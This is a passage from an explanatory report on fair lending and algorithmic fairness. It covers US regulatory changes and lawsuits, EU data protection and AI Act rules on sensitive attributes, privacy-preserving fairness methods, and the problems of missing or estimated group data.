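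Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate their applicants' race to check for disparities. The agency declined, saying the answer would be too detailed for a regulation. The rule doesn't forbid such checks, but cautious lenders may stop making them. Two companies that test credit models for bias, BLDS and SolasAI, say they have already lost work because of the rule, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

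That complaint began the first lawsuit against the rule, in Washington in May 2026. The plaintiffs argue that the statute's phrase "on the basis of" also appears in the *Griggs* decision on disparate impact, and that a Senate report on the statute cited *Griggs* as a guide. They add that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the statute to intentional discrimination. The CFPB replies that the text outweighs the legislative history. Of the four federal appeals courts that had considered the question, two found that the statute covers disparate impact and two assumed it does without deciding.

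The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the two sides will exchange arguments until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the agency. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second lawsuit, in Massachusetts, on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

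Even if the plaintiffs win, lenders may not be liable for what they did while the rule was in force. The statute protects anyone who relies in good faith on an official regulation, even if a court later strikes it down. A lender concerned only with the federal credit statute therefore has little legal reason to correct an ordinary blind model, and using group membership directly is still unlawful.

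### What still gives lenders a reason to correct their models

Mortgage lenders can still be sued for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court held in 2015. That decision also eases the worry about blind corrections, because the majority wrote that public bodies may pursue race-neutral measures with an awareness of race.

State law can apply to every kind of loan. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million and set up a testing programme. The state's attorney general had alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that Earnest had failed to test the model for such effects. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025 that cover lending, housing and employment. In Illinois, a law in force since January 2026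 forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, or to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group.

Under the executive order, the attorney general must examine whether federal law overrides such state laws. That would be hard to establish for credit, because the federal statute lets states give applicants stronger protection than it does. The CFPB said it has no authority to tell lenders how to comply with other laws on disparate impact.

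A lender that operates nationally therefore still has to measure its disparities and look for a model that narrows them. It can't use group-specific cut-offs, because state laws generally prohibit those too. If it retrains a blind model to comply with Massachusetts law, it should record this purpose and that the features it kept all help to predict repayment. Otherwise, under the new federal commentary, a refused applicant could use the retraining as evidence that the lender meant to favour someone else.

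## Privacy: whether the attribute may be held when a decision is made

A lender has to know its applicants' groups to measure disparities between them, but in Europe it may have no right to record this information. Equality law governs what a lender does with the sensitive attribute. Data protection law applies earlier, because it requires a legal reason for holding the attribute at all, and another for each new purpose. A lender might therefore have permission to test a model on the ethnic origin of last year's applicants, but not to look up the ethnic origin of the person applying today. The lender needs only the first permission to use a blind classifier, but it needs both to use a classifier with a separate cut-off for each group.

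### Ethnic origin and health, but not sex or age

The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Anyone who processes personal data, which includes collecting, storing or using it, needs one of six legal grounds. The most flexible is a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. Article 9 prohibits processing special category data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and a legitimate interest is not one of them. Special category data are data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; data about health, sex life or sexual orientation; genetic data; and biometric data used to identify someone.

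Disability usually counts as health data, which is on the GDPR's list of special categories, but sex and age are not on that list. A lender can record them under the ordinary rules if it can show that it needs them. The French rail company SNCF Connect made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" when they bought a ticket online. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company doesn't need this information to sell a ticket or to write to its customers politely. A lender would have a better reason to record sex if it used the data to close a gap it had measured between men and women.

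Data protection law is therefore strictest about ethnic origin, and equality law also forbids separate cut-offs for ethnic groups. For sex, equality law is the main obstacle. A European employer has the best chance of satisfying both sets of laws when the characteristic is age.

### Why consent is a weak basis

One of the ten exceptions is explicit consent. Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice*, point out that developers of fair models will often need it, because they can't rely on their legitimate interests. But consent is valid only if people give it freely, meaning they can refuse without suffering for it. A job applicant, or someone who urgently needs a loan, may well suspect that a refusal will count against them. People can also withdraw their consent at any time.

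Group-specific cut-offs make this harder, because the lender has to say what the data are for. The lender also needs a cut-off for people who don't answer. In the two-group lending example, if that cut-off is set at 4/9, the fair cut-off for group B, nobody in group A has a reason to answer. If it is higher, people in group B lose by refusing, and their consent is no longer clearly free.

### Attributes that a lender infers

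Article 9 still applies if a lender infers special category data instead of asking for it. In 2022 the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required officials to declare their interests online, including the name of their spouse or partner. It held that publishing the name was processing special category data, because the name could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data about the customer, even though the customer might be buying for someone else.

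On this reasoning, a lender that estimates ethnic origin from surnames and postcodes is processing special category data even when its estimates are wrong. The same is probably true of a lender that uses Hou and Zhang's blind method, which explicitly calculates each applicant's probability of belonging to each group. A blind model trained under a fairness constraint is a harder case, because it never produces such an estimate but its weights may contain the equivalent of one. The court will have to set a limit, because if any feature that gives some indication of ethnic origin were special category data, lenders could hardly use an address.

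Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, beliefs or sexual orientation. An employer therefore can't obtain candidates' race by estimating it from their video interviews. The ban doesn't cover labelling lawfully acquired images, so a developer may still label training photographs to check that the collection is balanced.

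### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

Another exception in Article 9 lets the EU or a member state authorise processing by law for reasons of substantial public interest. Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 gave such an authorisation. It allowed providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to process special category data to find and correct bias, but only in high-risk systems such as those used in hiring and lending. It didn't cover deployers, the organisations that use the systems, so a bank that bought a credit model could not rely on it to check how the model treated the bank's customers.

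In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Article 4a that would extend the permission to deployers and to all AI systems, and loosen the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The EDPB, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, responded in January 2026 with *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*. They supported the extension in principle, reasoning that processing sensitive data carries risks but uncorrected bias may harm more people. They asked legislators to restore strict necessity, give examples, and limit the permission for lower-risk systems to cases where the bias could do sufficiently serious harm.

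The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), follows most of this advice. It restores the strict necessity requirement for everyone and gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. It has no separate test of seriousness. For lower-risk systems and for deployers, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

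The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It therefore removed Article 10(5) six days before that provision was due to apply, on 2 August.

Article 4a sets six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias effectively.
2. Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
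3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

The European Disability Forum (EDF), an umbrella group for disability organisations, opposed the change. In *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*, it objects that organisations can now use data about people's disabilities without asking them, and will mostly judge for themselves whether they need the data. It adds that far more organisations are now allowed to use such data than are required to test for bias. The EDF wants disabled people to help design AI systems on fair terms, instead of supplying data for products that others own.

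EDF reports that the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions also warned against normalising large-scale collection of sensitive data. More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts asked legislators to exclude children's data from Article 4a, but the legislators did not do so.

The point about duties is the strongest, because Article 4a expressly creates no obligation to look for bias, and the same regulation postponed the main duties for hiring and lending systems until December 2027. Until then, the AI Act lets companies collect the data without requiring them to fix any bias. Data protection authorities can investigate misuse, but nobody has to approve a company's reasoning in advance.

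### Could Article 4a cover every applicant?

A lender using a group-aware classifier needs every applicant's ethnic origin for as long as the classifier is in use. Article 4a arguably allows this. Applying separate cut-offs is a way of correcting bias, and the new permission also covers deployers, which make the decisions. The article's second paragraph, unlike its first, isn't tied to the rules on training and testing data.

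The conditions weigh against the lender. To show strict necessity, it would have to explain why a blind rule isn't good enough. It could point to the blind rule's extra errors, as it could when defending separate cut-offs by age. But the blind rule does close the gap, so a court might find that it corrects the bias effectively despite those errors. A lender whose data resembled the Adult census dataset would have no case, because Hou and Zhang found almost no difference there between rules with and without the attribute.

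Deletion is a bigger problem, because a lender that corrects each decision separately never finishes correcting. It could delete each applicant's group immediately after the decision, which would satisfy the wording for that record. But to check equal opportunity, the lender needs to know the groups of the people who repay, and it learns who they are only years later, when that data would be gone. If it kept the data until then, it would hold a permanent register of its customers' ethnic origin, which is hard to describe as processing the data "exceptionally".

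Article 4a therefore probably allows a lender to use the sensitive attribute to learn the cut-offs but not to apply them. The lender could lawfully work out the fair cut-off for each group but would have no lawful way to know which one to use for the next applicant. The regulation is only a few months old, so a court may still interpret it more broadly.

Even if lenders were permitted to process ethnic origin to correct bias, Article 22 of the GDPR would still be an obstacle for many of them. It restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as refusing a loan. These decisions may not be based on special category data, which includes ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards. Permission to correct bias does not clearly allow a lender to use ethnic origin to decide someone's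 application. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, so having an employee sign off on the outcome may not avoid the restriction.

UK law is more explicit. The UK kept Article 9 after leaving the EU, and its Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality between groups. They don't need consent, although people can object in writing. But the exception doesn't apply if the purpose is to make a decision about a particular person, so an auditor can rely on it but the operator of a group-aware classifier can't.

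### Differential privacy

Computer scientists have developed several ways to use sensitive data without exposing individuals. The best known is differential privacy. A training procedure is differentially private if changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result it could produce. Designers achieve this by adding random noise. A number called $\varepsilon$ limits the change, so that no result becomes more than $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy.

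Jagielski and coauthors, in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, show that this protection can require giving up more accuracy or fairness when a rule may not use the attribute. A version of their example with round numbers has 1,000 past borrowers and one feature, whether a person has a savings account.

| Borrowers | With savings account | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, defaulted | 0 | 500 |
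| Group B, defaulted | 10 | 240 |
| Group B, repaid | 250 | 0 |

Under the fairness rule, the share of defaulters who get a loan may differ by at most 4 percentage points between the groups. A blind lender can approve everyone with a savings account, refuse everyone, or choose between these two rules at random. Approving the savers results in only 10 errors and gives loans to 4% of B's defaulters and none of A's, which is just within the limit.

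Now suppose that one more of B's 250 defaulters had a savings account. If the blind lender approved the savers, it would accept 11 of the 250, or 4.4%, which is over the limit. To stay within it, the lender has to refuse everyone with a probability of 1 in 11, which raises its expected errors from 10 to about 33.

A lender that may use the attribute has a cheaper way out. It can approve all of group A, regardless of savings, with a probability of about 0.4%. This accepts enough of A's defaulters to bring the difference back to 4 points, and the expected errors rise only to about 14. (It is a perverse kind of fairness, since the lender meets the limit by making a few more bad loans.)

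Differential privacy has to hide these jumps, because anyone who saw the lowest achievable error could work out whether that one borrower had a savings account. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the standard method would need to add noise averaging at least 2.3 percentage points for the blind lender. For the lender that has the attribute, the jump in this example is only 0.4 points. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* proves that the blind lender's jump can grow in inverse proportion to the permitted difference, so halving that difference roughly doubles the noise. The aware lender's jump depends only on the number of records, as long as neither group has too few defaulters.

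The proof concerns how precisely one can report the lowest achievable error, so it is only indirect evidence about the classifiers people would actually train. It also changes a borrower's savings, whereas the paper's methods mainly protect information about which group the borrower belongs to. A small variation that changes the borrower's group instead suggests that this difference doesn't matter much. Suppose 2 of A's defaulters and 11 of B's have savings accounts. Moving one of those two from A to B raises the lowest error from 1.3% to 4.3% without the attribute, but only to 1.7% with it.

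The researchers also built two private learning methods. One adds noise to a few counts of decisions, groups and outcomes, then adjusts the decisions for each group. With two groups, 100,000 records and $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise is guaranteed to raise the error by no more than about a quarter of a percentage point in 95% of cases. The other method adds noise throughout a long training process and can produce a blind classifier. They tested both on records of about 2,000 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. Only the first gave good results at useful levels of privacy. They estimate that the second would need about ten times as much data to get the same results with meaningful privacy.

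Differential privacy protects the people in the training data but not new applicants. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) trains private scores on labelled data, then uses noisy calculations on unlabelled data to find the corrections that achieve demographic parity. The fairness error shrinks almost as fast as it would without privacy, in proportion to $\log(N)/\sqrt N$ for $N$ unlabelled people. But the finished rule applies a different correction to each group, so every applicant still has to reveal their group.

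Differential privacy also does not stop a lender from guessing someone's race. If a zip code reveals race, the lender may still learn that connection from a differentially private model. Differential privacy guarantees only that the lender learns little more about someone in the data than it would have if that person had withheld their race.

### Attributes randomised before collection

People can also add the noise themselves, so that nobody else holds their true answer. In the simplest version, called randomised response, a person reports their real group with a certain probability and the other group otherwise. At $\varepsilon = 1$, 73% of reports are true. A single report doesn't prove which group a person belongs to, but a researcher who knows the probability can estimate the size of each group.

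Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, worked out which kind of noise most weakens the link between group and outcome in the training data. In the best scheme for two groups, people in the larger group report either group with equal probability. At $\varepsilon = 1$, people in the smaller group report their true group 82% of the time. On the Adult dataset, a model trained on such data was 86.1% accurate and had a demographic-parity gap of 11.0 points, compared with 11.5 points for an established post-processing method set to the same accuracy.

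That closes only a small part of the gap. A lender that needs a smaller gap can set a stricter target in the post-processing method and accept some loss of accuracy, while noise in the training data gives it much less control. The noise probably works by teaching the model to rely less on the attribute, so it behaves more like a model without it. In their comparisons with other kinds of noise, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh also gave the finished models the true attributes of the people in the test data. The noise protected the people who supplied the training data, but real applicants would have had to state their group truthfully.

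Applicants could instead randomise their answers at decision time. The lender would then have the same kind of clue as in the earlier version of the two-group example, one that is right for a known share of people and unrelated to repayment. Comparing the errors of the best equal-opportunity rule across values of $\varepsilon$ shows how many errors this privacy would add.

| Applicants who report their true group | $\varepsilon$ | Errors |
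|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0 | 29.4% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 28.7% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 27.9% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 27.4% |
| 100% | no limit | 27.2% |

Randomising the reported attribute can give applicants a fair amount of privacy for a modest loss of accuracy, but randomly chosen people in group B then face the stricter cut-off meant for group A. It may also fail to satisfy Article 9, because a report that is probably true is still evidence of a person's ethnic origin.

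### Encrypted attributes

A method by Kilbertus and colleagues lets a lender train a fair model without seeing anyone's group. Each person splits the code for their group into two numbers that look random and sends one to the lender and the other to a regulator. For example, someone whose code is 1 might draw the random number 37 and send it to the regulator, then send 64 to the lender. The two add up to 101, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 100. Neither number alone reveals anything about the group, but the lender and the regulator can run a joint calculation on both and learn only its result.

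This lets the lender train a model under a constraint that approximates demographic parity, the regulator certify that the model meets the constraint, and a refused applicant have the regulator check that the lender used the certified model. On a laptop, training took from one minute for 512 records to nearly two hours for 65,536, and certification took less than a second. Accuracy stayed within four percentage points of that of an ordinary fair method. The hardest case was COMPAS, where the researchers imposed the constraint for seven sensitive attributes at once and the model tended to refuse everyone.

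The scheme works only if the lender and the regulator don't secretly pool their numbers. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* points out that it also protects only the calculation. Some finished models contain training records, and anyone who inspects such a model can read the sensitive attribute if it was among the inputs. A lender can address this by combining encryption with differential privacy. Encryption is also the kind of safeguard that Article 4a requires, although sending half of each answer to a regulator might seem to break the rule against sharing the data, even if neither half is readable.

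The finished model in this scheme does not use the sensitive attribute, so encryption helps with training and audits but not with separate cut-offs. In principle, the lender and the regulator could apply the cut-offs jointly, with the lender learning only the decision. But even if the regulator could take part in every loan application, the decisions would reveal some applicants' groups. In the two-group example, a lender that sees a score of 0.5 and an approval knows that the applicant belongs to group B. The lender would learn the group of every applicant who scores between the two cut-offs, which is one applicant in eight.

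## When the attribute is missing, withheld or wrong

Encryption can hide an applicant's group from a lender, but only after the applicant has stated it. Companies often don't ask, and when they do, many people refuse to answer and some answers are wrong. Even a lender legally allowed to use a separate cut-off for each group would still have to decide how to treat applicants whose group is missing or wrongly recorded.

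### Data that companies never collected

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 machine-learning teams at 10 large companies and then surveyed 267 practitioners. Many teams had demographic data only for whole schools or regions, if they had any. Companies that make software for US schools, for example, usually can't collect pupils' race or sex because of district policies and privacy law. Of the survey respondents asked, 70% said tools for checking fairness without individual demographic data would be at least very useful.

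Data about whole institutions are a poor substitute for data about individuals. One interviewee pointed out that a team may know a school's demographic make-up but not whether only its gifted or only its remedial pupils use the product. A team working on automated hiring built a tool to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and IP addresses, but found it buggy and decided not to use it. Holstein and colleagues recruited partly from teams whose products had already been in the news for bias, so their interviewees had probably tried harder than most to address it.

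Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations, mostly technology companies in the United States, for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020). Nearly all the companies that gathered their own data had data on people's age and gender, but few had data on race, except in hiring, healthcare and parts of finance. Company lawyers often blocked new data collection, partly because data that reveal a disparity can become evidence in a lawsuit.

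A company may also have the attribute for training but not at decision time. The hiring companies in the study had reliable data on sex and race, generally from their clients. They typically used these data only to reduce bias before launch, because using them in a running system faced too many practical and legal constraints.

### What US lenders may ask

Regulation B generally forbids a creditor to ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is for mortgages. A lender must ask people who apply for a mortgage to buy or refinance their main home, so that regulators can monitor the lender, but applicants may decline to answer. For other loans, a lender may ask as part of a "self-test", a voluntary check of its own compliance. It must then tell applicants that they need not answer and that the law forbids it to discriminate on the basis of their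 answers. Using those answers to choose each applicant's cut-off would be illegal discrimination of this kind.

Few lenders use even this option. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how US lenders test their models for discrimination. Regulators had accepted estimates of race for this purpose, so lenders had little reason to ask applicants for their actual race, which Black and colleagues call a "perverse incentive". Most other characteristics have no equally accepted estimate. One engineer said that lenders mostly tested for discrimination by race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

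The people who build the models often can't see even the estimates. Many lenders have a separate compliance team that tests each finished model and sends it back if the disparities are too large. One engineer described being told to change a model without being allowed to see what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its modellers a tool that reports a rough measure of bias, but limited how often they could run it, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out the demographic data indirectly. A lender this careful is unlikely to build a system that looks up the race of each new applicant.

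Black and colleagues didn't interview anyone from small lenders or state regulators, and they finished their interviews before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Most participants said they did this work because they expected regulators to examine it, so lenders probably have less reason to gather group data now.

### People who don't answer, and answers that don't fit

LinkedIn invites its US members to state their race in a voluntary survey, and about 6% have done so, according to Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. Members who chose to respond may differ from those who didn't, so the company tried to correct for this statistically. The corrected figures showed which group its systems favoured, but the size of the gap was unreliable. That would be a serious problem for anyone setting cut-offs, because the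 size determines how far to move them.

People often refuse to share the attribute because they don't trust the company. When one social media team asked its users whether they would share more about themselves, they generally said no and wanted to know what the platform would then stop showing them. Someone at a financial company told Andrus and colleagues that response rates to its optional surveys were extremely low, and that better data might increase its legal liability. The company used the few answers it got only to check data from other sources.

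People who don't answer are also hard to treat as a single group. One platform in the same study recorded gender as male, female, custom or unknown. "Custom" doesn't always mean non-binary, and "unknown" covers both people who declined to say and people who never filled in the field. A lender could calculate a cut-off that gives the "unknown" group the same approval rate as the others, but the people in that group have little in common, and the right cut-off would change whenever the lender redesigned its form.

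Sometimes people can't supply the relevant attribute. If a platform's users treat one another differently by race, the relevant attribute is the race that others perceive, which may differ from the one a person would report. A company that wanted to study this would have to guess everybody's race, as one consultant told Andrus and colleagues, and it could expect a backlash.

### A reason to lie

When the group an applicant reports determines the cut-off, applicants have a reason to misreport it. In the two-group lending example, the fair cut-offs are 5/9 for group A and 4/9 for group B. Someone from A who scores 0.5 gets a loan only by claiming to belong to B, and making that claim never hurts an applicant's chances. If everyone in A claimed to belong to B, the lender would in effect use B's cut-off for all applicants, and the gap would be 11 points. If half of the people in A who stood to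 gain did so, the gap would be between 5 and 6 points.

The lender can't solve this by adjusting the cut-offs. As long as they differ, every applicant does better by giving the answer that has the lower cut-off. If applicants act only in their own interest and the lender can't check their answers, the answers contain no information, and the lender is no better off than if it didn't have the attribute.

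Age is easy to check because it appears on identity documents, and sex usually is too. In India, caste certificates let institutions check who is eligible for reserved places. Most Western countries have no official record of a person's race, so a lender that wanted to verify it would have to employ people to judge whether applicants look or sound like members of the race they report.

### What wrong records do to the correction

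Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, worked out when a fairness correction still helps if the records of people's groups contain errors. They studied a version of Hardt and colleagues' method that randomly changes some of a model's yes-or-no decisions, with different probabilities for each group. They assumed that the errors are in the data used to choose those probabilities, and that the decision-maker knows each new person's true group. This could happen in hiring, for example, if an employer had to guess the sex of past applicants but meets the new ones.

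With enough data, the correction never widens the gap if two conditions hold:

1. Among people with the same true group and the same outcome, errors in the record are unrelated to the model's original decision.
2. For each outcome, the error rates of the two groups add up to at most 100%, and neither is 100% by itself.

Suppose both groups are equally common among people who would repay, and the records are wrong for a share $\gamma$ of each. The bound that Awasthi and colleagues prove then becomes

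$$\text{remaining gap} \le 2\gamma \times \text{original gap}.$$

If 10% of the records are wrong, 10% of the people in each recorded group belong to the other one. This makes the two groups look more alike, so the measured gap is only 80% of the real one. The correction removes the measured gap and leaves up to 20% of the real one. An original gap of 14 points would shrink to at most 2.8 points.

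The second condition is easy to meet, since it allows records that are barely better than a coin toss. The first is much more fragile. Awasthi and colleagues give an example where a model approves 65% of the repayers in one group and 60% in the other. The only errors in the records are that some rejected repayers from the first group, about 5% of that group's repayers, are listed in the second. This makes the first group's approval rate look like 69% and the second's like 57%. The correction then acts on a gap of almost 12 points when the real one is 5, so it overshoots and leaves the first group 6 points behind.

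They also tested the method on 1,885 people's answers about drug use. They guessed each person's gender from two personality scores, with a 40% error rate, and used the guesses to correct predictions of who had taken a drug. For amphetamines, the gap between men and women fell from 8.5 to 7.6 points among people who had taken the drug and from 10.6 to 6.5 among those who hadn't. For cannabis, the gap among people who hadn't taken it rose from 5.2 to 7.3 points, which they attribute to the small sample. On the Adult census data, the gap grew sharply when they introduced errors in the sensitive attribute only for people the model had misclassified.

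Many lenders would face a harder problem, because they don't know the new applicant's group either. Suppose the lender in the two-group example has found the right cut-offs but has the wrong group on file for a random share of applicants.

| Applicants with the wrong group on file | Repayers approved in A | Repayers approved in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 69.1% | 0 |
| 10% | 70.2% | 67.4% | 2.8 points |
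| 20% | 71.4% | 65.7% | 5.7 points |
| 50% | 74.7% | 60.5% | 14.2 points |

Random errors therefore undo part of the correction but do no further harm until the records are close to worthless. Errors that depend on the score can be far more harmful. If 10% of each group have the wrong record and all of these people score between the two cut-offs, the lender approves 79% of A's repayers and 57% of B's. This gap of 22.5 points is much larger than it would be with no correction. The same error rate could leave only a small gap if different people were misrecorded.

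### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual way to fill in missing data on race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two kinds of census figures. The first shows how the people with a given surname divide by race, and the second shows what share of each race lives in a given area. For each race,

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, area}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{area} \mid \text{race}).$$

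Suppose half of the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The surname alone gives even odds that the applicant is Black, and the neighbourhood raises them to four to one, an estimated probability of 80%.

The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. Osoba and colleagues list other known weaknesses, including accuracy that varies with age, overly narrow categories, and biased estimates of the gaps between groups. LinkedIn's version has six categories and uses tables from the 2010 census.

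The worst problem for cut-offs is that the errors are not random. A Black applicant with a common English surname who lives in a wealthy, mostly white suburb will get a low predicted probability of being Black, and probably also has a better credit score than the average Black applicant. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that their first condition could plausibly hold if a lender predicted race from surnames and creditworthiness from income. Using addresses to predict race as well makes the condition much less plausible, because where people live depends heavily on what they earn.

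Even random errors distort measurement. Suppose a lender approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. If 20% of the people labelled Black are really white, and 5% of those labelled white are really Black, the lender will measure approval rates of 69% for white applicants and 54% for Black applicants, a gap of 15 points instead of 20. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that the same kind of mixing occurs in the statistical models auditors use, and that it pulls estimated disparities towards the majority group even when most labels are right. Sharma therefore advises lenders that use estimated race to look for proxies to lower their threshold for flagging a feature.

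Non-random errors can also make the measured gap too large. This may happen if BISG mostly misses better-off Black applicants, because the people it labels as Black are then poorer than Black applicants in general. Wang and colleagues note that a weak proxy can lead to either an underestimate or an overestimate. A lender that has only the BISG estimates can't tell whether its measured gap is too small or too large.

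### Fairness for the estimated group

A lender could estimate each applicant's group and then equalize approval rates across the estimated groups. Generali Lince and colleagues show that this doesn't equalize them across the real groups. In an invented case with 100 applicants from each group, the estimate is right for 80% of people, but the real groups' approval rates can still be far apart.

| | Really in A | Really in B | Approved |
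|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated to be in A | 80 | 20 | 50, all really in A |
| Estimated to be in B | 20 | 80 | 50, of whom 20 are really in A |

The lender approves half of each estimated group, which satisfies demographic parity between the estimated groups. But it approves 70 of the 100 people who are actually in A and 30 of the 100 in B. Within each estimated group, it still favours members of A, and no check that uses only the estimates can reveal this. The same can happen whenever the features behind a decision are linked to the real group in ways that the estimate does not capture.

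Generali Lince and colleagues predicted grades for 20,649 law students and crime rates for 1,994 US communities. Their method, which uses the probability of belonging to each group directly, gave a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than guessing the group and then applying a group-aware correction. A lender with a BISG estimate would therefore do better to use it as another feature in a blind rule than as a substitute for the applicant's race, but US credit law would forbid both uses.

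### Estimates used only in totals

Estimates of a sensitive attribute are more useful for describing large numbers of people than for deciding about one person. LinkedIn measures the fairness of its ranking systems without assigning any member to a race. Someone who is 80% likely to be Black adds 0.8 to the total for Black members. One team holds these probabilities and another holds the scores from the ranking system. The teams combine the data in encrypted form, decrypt only the totals, and delete the data about individuals. Osoba and colleagues, who work at LinkedIn, report that the company already runs this system on the rankings in two of its products. The system detects disparities but doesn't correct them.

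The US Justice Department accused Meta of showing housing ads to different people depending on their race and sex, in breach of the Fair Housing Act. To settle the case in 2022, Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. Once enough people have seen a housing ad, the system compares their mix of recorded sex and BISG-estimated race with that of the wider audience the advertiser chose. If the two differ, it changes the bids in the auction that decides who sees the ad next. The comparison uses totals with random noise added, and the part of the system that adjusts the bids doesn't see any individual's sex or estimated race.

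The settlement required that, by the end of 2023, the difference between viewers and audience be at most 10% for 91.7% of the larger housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race. Meta later extended the system to ads for jobs and credit. The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, after which Meta would be free to decide whether to continue using the system. A 2026 paper by Osoba and colleagues still describes the system in the present tense.

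This design suits advertising, where a company makes millions of small decisions and can adjust later ones if earlier ones are unbalanced. It would suit lending less well, because the system has no group label for an individual and can change the totals only by favouring people with certain other features. In lending, this would be a blind fair classifier, with the same extra errors and legal problems. The system's success would also depend on BISG's estimates, so Meta could meet its target for estimated race while the actual racial mix of viewers remained unbalanced.

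### Names and free text

A decision-maker may also use the attribute even if nobody has recorded or estimated it. A name on a CV can reveal gender, and so can a combination of details such as someone's browsing history, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out. Language models are very good at picking up such clues. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and coauthors gave models Reddit comments and asked them to infer facts about the users, such as sex, age, income and location. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and today's models are much more capable.

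These clues can affect decisions. Hofmann and coauthors reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English, and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials, even though the text never mentioned race.

An employer that gives cover letters to a language model therefore can't assume that its decisions are blind to group membership. It could ask the model to guess each applicant's group and apply a separate cut-off for each group, but this would have the weaknesses of BISG and a new one. Within a race, education affects both how people write and how employers rate them, so the guesses are likely to be wrong most often for people whose scores are unusual for their group.

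### Letting people choose

Some researchers assume that people will share a sensitive attribute if sharing it benefits them. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, train a separate model for each group and require that no group would be better off with a different one. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, restate this requirement as two guarantees. Let $R_k(h)$ be the error rate of model $h$ on group $k$, $h_k$ that group's own model, and $h_0$ a single model trained on everyone.

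$$\text{Rationality: } R_k(h_k) \le R_k(h_0) \qquad \text{Envy-freeness: } R_k(h_k) \le R_k(h_j) \text{ for every other group } j$$

Suppose a single model misdiagnoses 20% of women and 10% of men. A model for women that misdiagnoses 15% of them satisfies rationality, and it is also free of envy if the men's model would misdiagnose more than 15% of women. Ustun and coauthors split the population step by step, using whichever attributes improve the models. For example, they might split by sex first and then by age among women only. In their tests on real data, this method increased accuracy, and the guarantees still held for people the models hadn't seen before.

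The guarantees apply to a group's average, so an individual woman may still get a better diagnosis from the men's model. They are also hard to check for small groups, whose models have little training data. Cai and colleagues try to avoid this, and the need for the attribute, by letting an algorithm find the groups whose members benefit most from a shared model. In their experiments, this method beat others that had the sensitive attributes. But the groups it finds needn't correspond to women or to any ethnic minority, so there is no guarantee about how those people fare.

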